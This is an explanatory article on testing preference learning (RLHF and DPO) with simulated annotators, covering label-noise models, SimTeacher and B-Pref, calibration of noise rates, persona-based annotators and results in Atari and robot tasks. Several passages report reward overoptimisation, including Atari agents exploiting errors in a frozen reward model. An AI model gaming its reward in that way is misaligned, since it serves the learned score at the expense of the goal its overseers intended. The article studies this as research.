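# Testing preference learning with simulated annotators: label noise and conflicting user groups

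## What does a test with simulated annotators measure?

Preference learning trains a computer system from comparisons. A person marks the better of two behaviours, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make the preferred kind of behaviour more likely. Chatbot developers rely on it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and roboticists use it for movements that are easy to recognise but hard to specify. The people who supply the comparisons make mistakes, hesitate and disagree with one another, and there are no known correct answers to check their labels against. To find out how much error, hesitation and disagreement a training method can tolerate, researchers often replace the people with *simulated annotators*, which are programs that label the comparisons and whose errors the experimenter controls.

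The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in a given situation. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) introduced the phrase in its title. In that work, a robot demonstrated a candidate policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the robot used the rankings to choose what to demonstrate next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The networks learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks while people judged less than 1% of what they did.

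### From a preference pair to a policy

A *preference pair* consists of two behaviours and a label saying which one the annotator preferred. For a robot, the behaviours may be two video clips a second or two long; for a language model, they are two responses to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. However, the label doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred one behaviour to the other.

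Turning such labels into a measure of quality takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each behaviour a hidden score, the reward r, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, the annotator picks A half the time. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 3 to 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. And the model already contains some inconsistency, since it allows an annotator to choose the worse behaviour now and then, mostly when the two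 are close.

Two routes lead from the labels to a policy. The older one is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Its first stage fits a *reward model*, a network that assigns a score to any response, by minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where x is the prompt, A the response that the label marks as preferred and B the other one. The loss shrinks as the network places A further above B. The second stage trains the policy π by reinforcement learning to maximise

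average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here y is a response that the policy generates, π₀ is the reference policy from which training starts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. The weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

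Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability π₀(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

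The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, the loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

−log σ( β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] ).

Training raises the probability of A relative to B and gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy's current ordering disagrees with the label. This weighting helps when the labels are right, but a reversed label has the largest effect on a policy that already orders the pair correctly.

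### The experiment, step by step

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) applies the full design to two text tasks: summarising forum posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue.

1. The experimenter chooses a *gold reward*, the scoring function that will count as the truth. Simulated robot tasks come with one. Language has none, so Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a large model of 11 billion parameters on human preference pairs and promoted it to that role. Whatever errors it took over from its human labels become correct answers from then on.
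2. The starting policy generates the pairs. Theirs was a model of 770 million parameters, which wrote eight responses to each prompt; they grouped the eight at random into four pairs.
3. The simulated annotator labels each pair. Without errors, it prefers the response with the higher gold reward.
4. The experimenter corrupts the labels by a known amount. The plainest method reverses each label with a fixed chance, the *flip probability* ε, whatever the pair contains. Other simulated annotators err more often when the gold rewards are close. The *noise rate* is the share of labels that end up contradicting the gold reward, and Gao, Alon and Metzler tuned each of three annotators to hit chosen rates from 5% to 50%.
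5. A training method, in their case DPO, learns from the corrupted pairs with no sign of which ones are wrong.
6. The gold reward scores the trained policy on new prompts. Repeating the whole procedure at each noise rate gives a *degradation curve*, performance plotted against the noise rate.

Researchers have used simulated annotators since the field got its name. In an experiment by Akrour and colleagues, two robots explored an arena together, and a rule replaced the human expert. The rule chose the preferred policy based on how many floor tiles the robots covered while close to each other. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later introduced a benchmark for robot control built around simulated annotators with several distinct kinds of error.

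Step 6 uses the gold reward because a learned reward is an unreliable measure of the policy trained on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on them, and then optimised policies against those smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. This *overoptimisation* happened even though every label agreed with the gold reward. So a drop in performance at a noise rate of, say, 20% is hard to attribute to the noise without the same run at zero.

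A simpler variant leaves out the gold reward and corrupts a human-labelled dataset. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it describes as a standard protocol, which picks a fixed share of the pairs at random and swaps the preferred and rejected responses. The experimenter then knows how much noise was added, but not how much was already there. If 30% of the original labels were wrong and the experimenter reverses a random 20% of all labels, 38% end up wrong (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and the point plotted at zero noise on the degradation curve actually has 30% noise.

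### Why simulate, and on what assumptions

Each human label costs little, but testing many conditions takes a lot of labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. The design above has three annotators, ten noise rates and two tasks, so it needs sixty differently labelled datasets. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also needed a great many labels because the effects they wanted to measure were small. Lee and colleagues say they used simulated annotators for speed, because researchers can't quickly compare candidate algorithms if each trial has to wait for people.

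Simulation also lets the experimenter repeat a run with the annotator's habits unchanged, varying one other thing or only the random seed. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the curves for synthetic labels average three to five runs, while those for human labels show only one.

The third reason to use simulated annotators is that the researcher knows the right answer. With real annotators, a researcher can count how often two people disagree, but needs some other standard to decide who is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements on chatbot replies, are noise, but acknowledges that preference data rest on subjective evaluation rather than objective truth. Such an estimate depends on the standard used to judge the labels, whereas in a simulation the researcher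 sets the noise rate.

That certainty comes from two assumptions: that a single gold reward exists, and that every departure from it is an error. Christiano and colleagues state the first precisely. A reward function *generates* a set of preferences if the annotator always prefers the clip with more total reward. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that ordinary reward modelling makes much the same assumption about real people, because it treats pooled labels as observations of one shared preference with random variation. They find this reasonable where disagreement comes from mistakes, but fragile where more than one answer is valid. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the annotator has a preference to report at all. Even they accept the standard view for many tasks with a clear difference in quality,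 which are probably the cases that a simulated annotator resembles most.

A result from robotics shows how the second assumption can fail. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that human labels contradict the built-in reward in 60% and 55% of pairs on two datasets from Adroit, a simulated robot hand. Random guessing would contradict the reward in only about half of the pairs, so unless the excess is due to chance in a small sample, the annotators were judging by something other than the reward. In that case, it is doubtful that the disagreement should be called noise, though the paper treats it as exceptionally heavy noise.

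### The measures

In robot control the usual score is the *normalised return*. Lee and colleagues define it as the average gold reward that a policy collects after training on preferences, divided by the average for a policy trained directly on the gold reward. A value of 0.8 means that the policy trained on preferences collected a fifth less reward. The score can exceed 1. With 1,400 error-free synthetic labels, the policies of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better on simulated robotics than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

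*Reward-model accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, fits reward models to 4,000 pairs of clips from simulated control tasks and tests them on another 1,000. Guessing gives 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on entirely random labels scored 53% and 45% on two public benchmarks. Measuring accuracy takes little compute because it needs no policy training, but the measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the test labels, so a perfect model scores only 80% if a fifth of them are wrong. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports 63.3% for DPO on human-labelled dialogues before adding any label flips, which could reflect a weak model, doubtful test labels or both. Second, accuracy describes the reward model on existing behaviours, whereas overoptimisation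 occurs on new ones that the policy finds during training.

For language models the common measure is the *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained policy's response to the reference policy's. Gao, Alon and Metzler use the gold reward as the judge. A win rate of 50% means that the judge prefers the trained policy no more often than the reference, and a lower one means that training made the responses worse by this measure. The win rate doesn't show how much better the preferred responses are. When there is no gold reward, another judge is needed. Rafailov and colleagues scored a sentiment task with the classifier that had generated its labels, but used GPT-4 to judge summaries and dialogue, after checking on summaries that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

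All three are averages, and an average can hide a group that the policy serves badly. If each *user group* has its own gold reward, the experimenter can score the policy separately for each group and report the lowest score, that of the *worst-off group*. Suppose one policy wins on 70% of prompts under the gold reward of a group that makes up 80% of users, and on 30% under the gold reward of the other 20%. Its average is 62%. A policy that wins on 60% of prompts for both groups has a lower average, but its score for the worst-off group is 60% instead of 30%.

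### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose response A over response B. Everyone may agree that A is better, but 30 pressed the wrong key (a *slip*). A may be only slightly better, so that any of the 100 could have chosen either response (a *close call*). Or 70 may want what A offers and 30 what B offers, and each would choose the same way again (a *difference in values*). A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these labels scores A 0.85 higher than B in every case, since σ(0.85) ≈ 0.7, but the right policy differs. If the split comes from slips, the policy should always give A. In a close call, giving B is only slightly worse. If values differ, the right response depends on who is asking, or on a decision about whose preference counts.

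Further evidence can separate slips, close calls and differences in values. Slips happen on easy pairs as well as hard ones, which is why Christiano and colleagues included in their model a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however large the difference in reward. Close calls are concentrated where the rewards are nearly equal. Asking the same people again can reveal differences in values, since Ghafouri and colleagues count stability over time among the marks of a genuine preference. They also warn that an unstable answer isn't necessarily a close call, because the annotator may have had no view and answered only because the form required it.

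The literature does not make these distinctions consistently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise from preference ambiguity, such as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long, but it also counts annotators who "disagree" as a form of noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and uses "disagreement" only for annotators who rank two responses the same way but grade them differently. For example, one annotator might call the worse response normal while another calls it bad.

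Real data can be hard to sort even when a study is designed for that purpose. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people rating each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses won a majority, which they read as a sign that several valid answers coexist. They illustrate this with the date of the country's independence, which is 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. But the participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rating were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The participants' written reasons are therefore better evidence of plural values than the count, which could also result from lenient judging.

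In a simulation, the experimenter chooses whether annotators disagree because of slips, close calls or different values. Flipping labels at random simulates slips. Simulating close calls requires an annotator whose errors depend on the gap in gold reward between the two responses, and simulating different values requires at least two gold rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* swaps labels at random to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but random swaps reproduce only the noise.

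## How is inconsistency built into a simulated annotator?

A simulated annotator begins as a rule that always prefers the behaviour with the higher gold reward. The experimenter then adds faults to the rule, each with a setting for how often or how strongly it distorts the labels. Robotics researchers often take these faults from SimTeacher, the algorithm Lee and colleagues wrote for the B-Pref benchmark. Others have since adapted SimTeacher to text, crowds of annotators and approval ratings.

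### SimTeacher, line by line

SimTeacher receives two clips of equal length and the gold reward at every time step. It has five settings: a choice temperature τ, a discount factor γ, a flip probability ε, and two thresholds, one for skipping a pair and one for declaring a tie. Lee and colleagues use 1/τ instead of τ and call 1/τ the rationality constant. The algorithm handles each pair in four steps.

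1. Add up the gold reward of each clip. If even the better clip falls short of the skip threshold, discard the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the two totals differ by less than the tie threshold, return the label (0.5, 0.5), which tells the reward model that the clips are equally good.
3. Otherwise, draw a preference at random, choosing A with probability σ((G(A) − G(B))/τ). Here G is a weighted total, the sum of γ^(H−t) · r(t) over the steps t = 1 to H of a clip, where r(t) is the gold reward at step t.
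4. With probability ε, reverse the preference drawn in step 3.

The annotator always picks the clip with the higher G as τ approaches zero, and picks either clip with equal probability as τ grows without limit. The discount factor γ makes the annotator *myopic*, like a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. The last step has a weight of 1, and earlier steps have progressively less. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight and the first 25 carry 7%. The discount applies only in step 3. The skip and tie tests use the plain totals, so they weight all steps equally even when SimTeacher is myopic.

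If several faults are active, they interact. Some of the reversals in step 4 correct a wrong choice from step 3, so the combined error rate is lower than the sum of the two. The same happens when an experimenter flips labels in an already noisy dataset.

Lee and colleagues test algorithms against six versions of SimTeacher. Five of them each differ from a perfect annotator in one setting, which isolates the effect of each fault.

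| Annotator | Setting | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | τ → 0, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always correct |
| Stoc | τ = 1 | Wrong mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Wrong on one pair in ten |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Correct, but no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Correct, but with ties on close pairs |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Wrong when the end of a clip misrepresents the rest |

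Only Stoc, Mistake and Myopic produce wrong labels. Stoc and Mistake err at random, so asking either one about the same pair many times and taking the majority would recover the right answer. Repetition would not correct Myopic's errors, because its temperature is zero and it labels a given pair the same way every time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each of these annotators alone may not match a real person, and they suggest combining faults to make more complex annotators.

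The thresholds have to adjust to the task because gold rewards have a different scale in each one. A tie threshold of 1 might cover nearly all pairs in one task and almost none in another. Lee and colleagues therefore set the threshold to 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If the policy earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5. The threshold rises as the policy improves, so algorithms that learn at different speeds are trained with slightly different annotators.

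### Adapting the faults to text

Gao, Alon and Metzler kept two of B-Pref's five annotator faults for language models, stochastic choice and random mistakes. They rejected myopia and ties as unrealistic, arguing that readers don't usually judge a text by its last part and that text annotation usually doesn't allow ties. They also rejected skipping, but gave no separate reason. Their objection to ties is more about the labelling form than about the annotators. Someone who sees no difference between two summaries but has to choose one will guess, and stochastic choice already covers this case, since σ(0) is 50%.

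They also added a fault of their own, for labels that come from an AI annotator or a reward model instead of a person. That gives three noise models:

- *Random flips.* This is step 4 of SimTeacher, applied to correct labels.
- *Stochastic choice.* The annotator prefers A with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ), where r is the gold reward. This is step 3 of SimTeacher without the discount.
- *Gaussian error.* The annotator adds a random error from a normal distribution to the gold reward of each response, then prefers the response with the higher corrupted score.

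If the Gaussian error on each response has a standard deviation of s, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of s√2. The annotator picks the worse response when this difference favors it by more than the gap in gold reward. This happens with probability Φ(−gap/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, 24% of labels are wrong when the gap is 1, and 1.7% when the gap is 3.

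Gao and colleagues interpret stochastic choice as randomness in the preference itself, and Gaussian error as the result of a reward model imperfectly learning what people want. In practice the two behave much alike, because both make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Gaussian error also understates how faulty a reward model can be, because it gives each response an independent error. A real reward model may overrate every long answer, and averaging would not remove that bias.

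A synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a separate annotator for each of these two kinds of error. One applies Gaussian error to the gap in gold reward. The other, a biased teacher, uses a reward function tilted in a fixed direction, so it consistently overrates whatever lies in that direction. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also goes beyond uniform flips, using errors that depend on features of the behaviour.

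### From temperature to noise rate

A flip probability translates directly into a noise rate: with ε = 0.2, about 20% of the labels are wrong. A temperature doesn't, because its effect depends on the gaps between the rewards. Under stochastic choice, the chance of a wrong label on a given pair is 1 − σ(gap/τ):

| Gap in gold reward | τ | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
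| 1 | 2 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% |

Doubling the temperature raises the error rate on the close pair by 11 percentage points. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 at τ = 1 cuts the error rate to about a sixth. Stochastic errors are therefore concentrated on close pairs, while random flips are spread evenly. In a dataset where half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 3, the overall noise rate at τ = 1 is 15.8%, and 85% of the wrong labels fall on the close pairs. Random flips with a probability of 15.8% produce the same noise rate, but only half of the wrong labels fall on close pairs, and the other half reverse clear judgements.

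In the example, discarding the close pairs cuts the noise rate from 15.8% to 4.7% if the errors are stochastic, but does not change it if they are random flips. Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern when they kept only pairs with a clear difference in gold reward. The noise rate fell for stochastic and Gaussian errors but stayed constant for random ones.

To get the noise rate of a whole dataset, average the chance of error over all its pairs:

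noise rate = average of 1/(1 + exp(|gap|/τ)).

The formula depends only on the ratio of gap to temperature. Doubling the gold reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but the temperature must also double to keep the annotator's error rate the same.

Gao and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the noise rate they wanted. They sampled 1,000 examples from each training set and raised the temperature in steps of 0.01 until the labels reached the target, and did the same with the standard deviation of the Gaussian error. The results differ between their two tasks, summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and helpful replies in a dialogue (Anthropic-Helpful):

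| Target noise rate | τ, TL;DR | τ, Anthropic-Helpful | s, TL;DR | s, Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.55 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.06 | 2.90 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 3.90 | 2.45 | 6.50 | 4.00 |
| 45% | 8.00 | 4.95 | 13.00 | 8.75 |

The temperature needed for a given noise rate depends on the dataset and the gold reward model. A noise rate of 20% requires a temperature of 0.9 on TL;DR but only 0.53 on Anthropic-Helpful, because the gold reward model for TL;DR gives more widely spaced scores. Using 0.9 on Anthropic-Helpful would make between 25% and 30% of the labels wrong.

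The table also shows that the noise rate approaches 50% slowly as the temperature rises. Going from 40% to 45% on TL;DR takes twice the temperature, and stochastic choice reaches 50% only as the temperature goes to infinity. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of 100 for the 50% point.

The published s is probably the standard deviation of the error in the gap, although the paper's formula has a separate error for each response. The values in the table are 1.6 to 1.8 times the temperature that gives the same noise rate, which fits a single error applied to the gap. If each response got its own error, s should be about 1.1 to 1.2 times that temperature. If the published s does describe the gap, adding an error with a standard deviation of 1.55 to each TL;DR summary would produce about 25% wrong labels instead of 20%.

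Without calibration, the added error can be too small to change many labels. *ABC-Align* sets the standard deviation of the error in the reward gap to 0.5 and describes roughly 30% of pairs as ambiguous as a result. But its gold reward is a weighted sum of 20 random features, and the gaps between two items have a standard deviation of about 6.3. The error rarely outweighs the gap, so only about 2.5% of the labels are wrong.

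Calibration is harder in robot control, where the policy produces new clips throughout training. If the policy's behaviours become more alike, the gaps shrink and the noise rate rises even though the temperature stays constant. The noise rate also depends on which pairs the training method selects for labelling. Lee and colleagues found that their Equal annotator declared more ties when the method selected pairs the reward model was uncertain about. A Stoc annotator with τ = 1 would presumably make more errors on those pairs for the same reason.

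### Pools of annotators

Real datasets come from many people, and some are more careful than others. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, imitate this with a pool of 100 scripted annotators. They randomly assign each annotator a temperature of 0, 0.2 or 1, a discount factor between 0.8 and 1, and a flip probability and a tie threshold that each lie between 0 and 0.2. Every annotator is equally likely to label a given pair. An annotator with a discount factor of 0.8 gives about half of its weight to the last three steps of a clip, and one with a flip probability of 0.2 reverses one label in five.

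Despite the title, the annotators in the pool differ only in their faults. All 100 start from the same gold reward, so without the faults they would give the same labels. Such a pool can test whether a training method works when annotators vary in reliability, but not whether it works when they want different things.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also lets the rationality constant 1/τ be negative. An expert with a constant of 1 is reliable, one with 0 guesses, and one with −1 is adversarial, meaning it tends to prefer the worse clip. The experiments combine these experts in various proportions, such as three reliable and one adversarial, and give each expert different pairs to label. An adversarial expert is more useful than a guessing one because a method that detects it can reverse its labels. The paper rescales the gold rewards to a standard deviation of 1 so that the constants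 mean the same thing in every run. Even a reliable expert mislabels about 27% of randomly chosen pairs if the rescaled rewards are roughly normally distributed.

Other designs start with real people's labels and add artificial errors. *PrefMoE* (2026) takes labels from 100 crowdworkers on simulated robot tasks and reverses a further 10%, 20% or 30% of those labels. The paper also varies the number of annotators from 10 to 100.

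### Approval labels for single clips

Some feedback asks a user to label a single clip good or bad instead of comparing clips. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted B-Pref's faults to this kind of feedback. Each of their scripted users scores a clip on three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, takes a weighted average between 0 and 1, and labels the clip "good" if the average is above 0.5. The weights differ from user to user, so the users disagree about how much each quality matters even before the researchers add any faults.

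With only one clip to judge, the distance between its score S and the threshold of 0.5 takes the place of the gap between two clips:

- Stochastic choice labels a clip good with probability σ((S − 0.5)/τ).
- Myopia computes the three qualities with more weight on later steps.
- A mistake reverses the label with probability ε.
- A tie becomes a label of 0.5 for any clip whose score lies close to the threshold.
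- Skipping removes labels at random.

Skipping changes the most between the two methods. SimTeacher discards a pair when both clips are poor, so its missing labels are concentrated among bad behaviours, which are common early in training. Kim and colleagues delete labels regardless of content, which leaves a smaller but representative sample.

They also mix faults within one user by applying one of the five, picked at random, to each label. The milder of their two noise conditions uses τ = 1, a discount factor of 0.9, a 10% chance of a mistake, a 10% chance of a skip and a tie zone of 0.1 on either side of the threshold. The stronger one uses τ = 2, a discount factor of 0.85, a 20% chance of a mistake, a 25% chance of a skip and a tie zone of 0.2. They report that the milder condition alters 16% of the original labels and the stronger one 28%. These figures include labels that change without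 being reversed, such as from 1 to 0.5, so they aren't noise rates.

The stochastic fault is far more severe in the study by Kim and colleagues than in B-Pref, although the milder condition has the same temperature of 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so no clip can be more than 0.5 from the threshold, and the chance of a correct label is at most σ(0.5), or 62%. Even a clip with a perfect score gets the wrong label 38% of the time. Stochastic choice applies to a fifth of the labels, so it accounts for at least 7.6 of the 16 percentage points. In B-Pref, the gap between two clips is a sum over as many as 50 steps. A clip that earns 0.1 more per step than its rival leads by 5 after 50 steps, and Stoc mislabels such a pair less than 1% of the time.

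### Language models as annotators

A scripted annotator needs a gold reward for every response, but a language model can simply be shown a prompt and two responses and asked which is better. The experimenter then has to measure the model's inconsistency rather than set it, unless they add errors themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a pool of 13 annotators that differ in the underlying model, prompt format, batch size and worked examples, and also reverses 25% of labels at random.

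Language models have a temperature, separate from τ, that controls how randomly they choose the next word. If a model can answer only "A" or "B", its chance of answering "A" is σ((score of A − score of B)/temperature), the same formula as for stochastic choice. But these scores measure how strongly the model favours each answer, not the gold reward of the responses. Raising the temperature adds errors on pairs where the model's two scores are close, which may not be the pairs that are close in quality. On a pair where the model strongly favours the worse response, raising the temperature makes the label right more often.

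Personas are another way to produce disagreement. The experimenter adds a description of a person to the prompt and asks the model to answer as that person would. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) used 1,000 descriptions, drawn at random from a collection of 200,000, in a task with two possible labels. It also ran the same prompt repeatedly without a persona to measure how much the labels varied from random sampling alone. This baseline is needed to tell how much of the disagreement came from the personas.

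More recent work focuses more on which people the personas represent. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) looks for a compact set of prompted models that together span a population's preferences. *TriAlign* (2026) defines 75 social groups from 14 demographic categories. Because existing persona collections have few members of some groups, it uses a language model to write new personas, each of which must belong to the target group and be meaningfully related to an existing persona. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) samples adults from a set of personas based on US census statistics, but doesn't treat their attributes as preferences. For example, owning a dog gives a persona certain routines, and its preferences emerge only when it goes through those routines in a simulation. This approach is more cautious, because a model given only someone's age and occupation has little to go on except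 stereotypes.

Detailed personas may not make the labels more realistic. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared personas that described the demographics and personalities of real study participants with generic personas that had no features. The two produced very similar preferences on design tasks, and the detailed ones matched the human answers no better. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) warns that small changes to a prompt can produce large differences in the output. Two personas may therefore disagree because their descriptions are worded differently, and an experimenter who treats them as two user groups would mistake this for a difference in values.

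A persona can also fail to stay in character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful after a single exchange. Additional training reduced such inconsistencies by more than 55%, but this was measured in conversations, not preference labels. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs no human reference. The persona fills in a personality questionnaire, then chooses between actions in set scenarios and answers open questions. The researchers then correlate its self-description with its behaviour. For well-documented personas, the check ranked different ways of building a persona in the same order as personality ratings from an online community did. However, it measures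 only whether a persona is consistent with itself, so a model that consistently plays a stereotype would also do well.

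## How fast does performance fall as more labels are wrong?

How fast performance falls depends on the task, the training method and the number of labels, so a degradation curve means little without those details. A noise rate of up to 10% did little harm in most of the Atari games tested in 2018, but the same rate hurt performance on simulated robot tasks in 2021. In the most detailed study of language models, from 2024, adding ten percentage points of noise reduced performance at least twice as much at the noisy end of the range as at the clean end.

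### Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, using labels either from contractors or from a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. The contractors' labels led to clearly lower scores in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors had mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, so the researchers had the program make random mistakes at various rates to see how much of the gap in scores such mistakes could explain.

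Each agent first imitated a few games played by an expert. It then played for 50 million steps, with rewards from a reward model. The program labelled 500 pairs of clips at the start and another 6,300 during training. The researchers refitted the reward model to all the labels after every 100,000 steps.

Label error rates of 5% to 10% had only a minor effect in most of the nine games, but they lowered scores significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that random mistakes partly explain the contractors' poor result in that game. They attributed the poor results in Breakout and Pong to the contractors caring more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

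Montezuma's Revenge is an exploration game in which points are rare. In most pairs neither clip contains any points, so the correct label is a tie, and only a small share of the labels carry information about what earns points. Suppose that one pair in twenty contains points. Of 6,800 labels, 340 are then informative and 6,460 are ties. If the annotator errs on 5% of both kinds, it gets 323 of the informative labels right and turns 323 ties into baseless preferences. About half of the preferences in the dataset are then spurious or reversed, although the noise rate is only 5%. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper doesn't specify how the program mislabelled ties.

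Points are also rare in Private Eye, but the label errors made less difference there. Training on preferences had already made the agent worse than plain imitation of the expert, so its performance had less room to fall.

The reward model also had some protection against errors. Like Christiano and colleagues, the researchers assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. When computing the loss, they replaced the model's predicted probability P with

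0.9 · P + 0.05.

A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption amounts to 5% wrong labels, the lower end of the contractors' range. The formula also caps the loss on any single label at −log 0.05, or about 3, however low a probability the model assigns to that label. The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so the same wrong labels might have reduced performance more in a reward model trained without the cap.

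Noisy labels also made overoptimisation more visible during training, when the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the learned reward rose. The agent recovered because the annotator kept labelling new clips and could mark the bad behaviour as soon as it became common. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because it exploited errors that the annotator was no longer correcting.

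### Simulated robots

Lee and colleagues used B-Pref to compare two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, under all six of their simulated annotators. PrefPPO is their updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, and it learns only from the current policy's behaviour. PEBBLE, which three of the four researchers had developed earlier, also learns from stored past behaviour. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all stored behaviour, so if the reward model recovers from a wrong label, the stored rewards are corrected too.

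The researchers trained both algorithms on four tasks. Two involved walking, one with a two-legged robot (Walker) and one with a four-legged robot (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm pressed a button or swept an object into a target. They ran each combination of algorithm, task and annotator ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, so a few unusually good or bad runs would not distort the comparison.

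PEBBLE did better in most cases, particularly with the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Equal and Skip, none of which gives wrong labels. Both often did poorly with Mistake, which reverses one label in ten, and with Stoc, which errs mostly on close pairs. Reversing 10% of the labels was thus often enough to hurt performance in these tasks. But B-Pref tests only one setting for each fault, so its results don't show how performance falls as the error rate rises.

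On Quadruped, perfect labels were not the best ones. Policies did better with Equal, which declares ties on close pairs, and with Skip, which discards pairs of poor clips, than with Oracle. For ties, the loss function suggests a reason. If Oracle prefers the first clip, the usual loss, −log σ(d), keeps shrinking as the clip's predicted lead d grows, even if it is better by a hair. If Equal declares a tie, the loss is

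−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is lowest at d = 0. For a pair of nearly equal clips, the tie is closer to the truth. Oracle's label has the right direction but pushes the model to exaggerate the difference.

Another result on Quadruped suggests that ties are useful. With a budget of 2,000 queries, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which pairs to label. Choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties and fewer definite preferences than the other methods, but led to better policies. The researchers expect uncertain pairs to give the reward model more information. The benefit of skipping is harder to explain, because skipping leaves the model with fewer labels.

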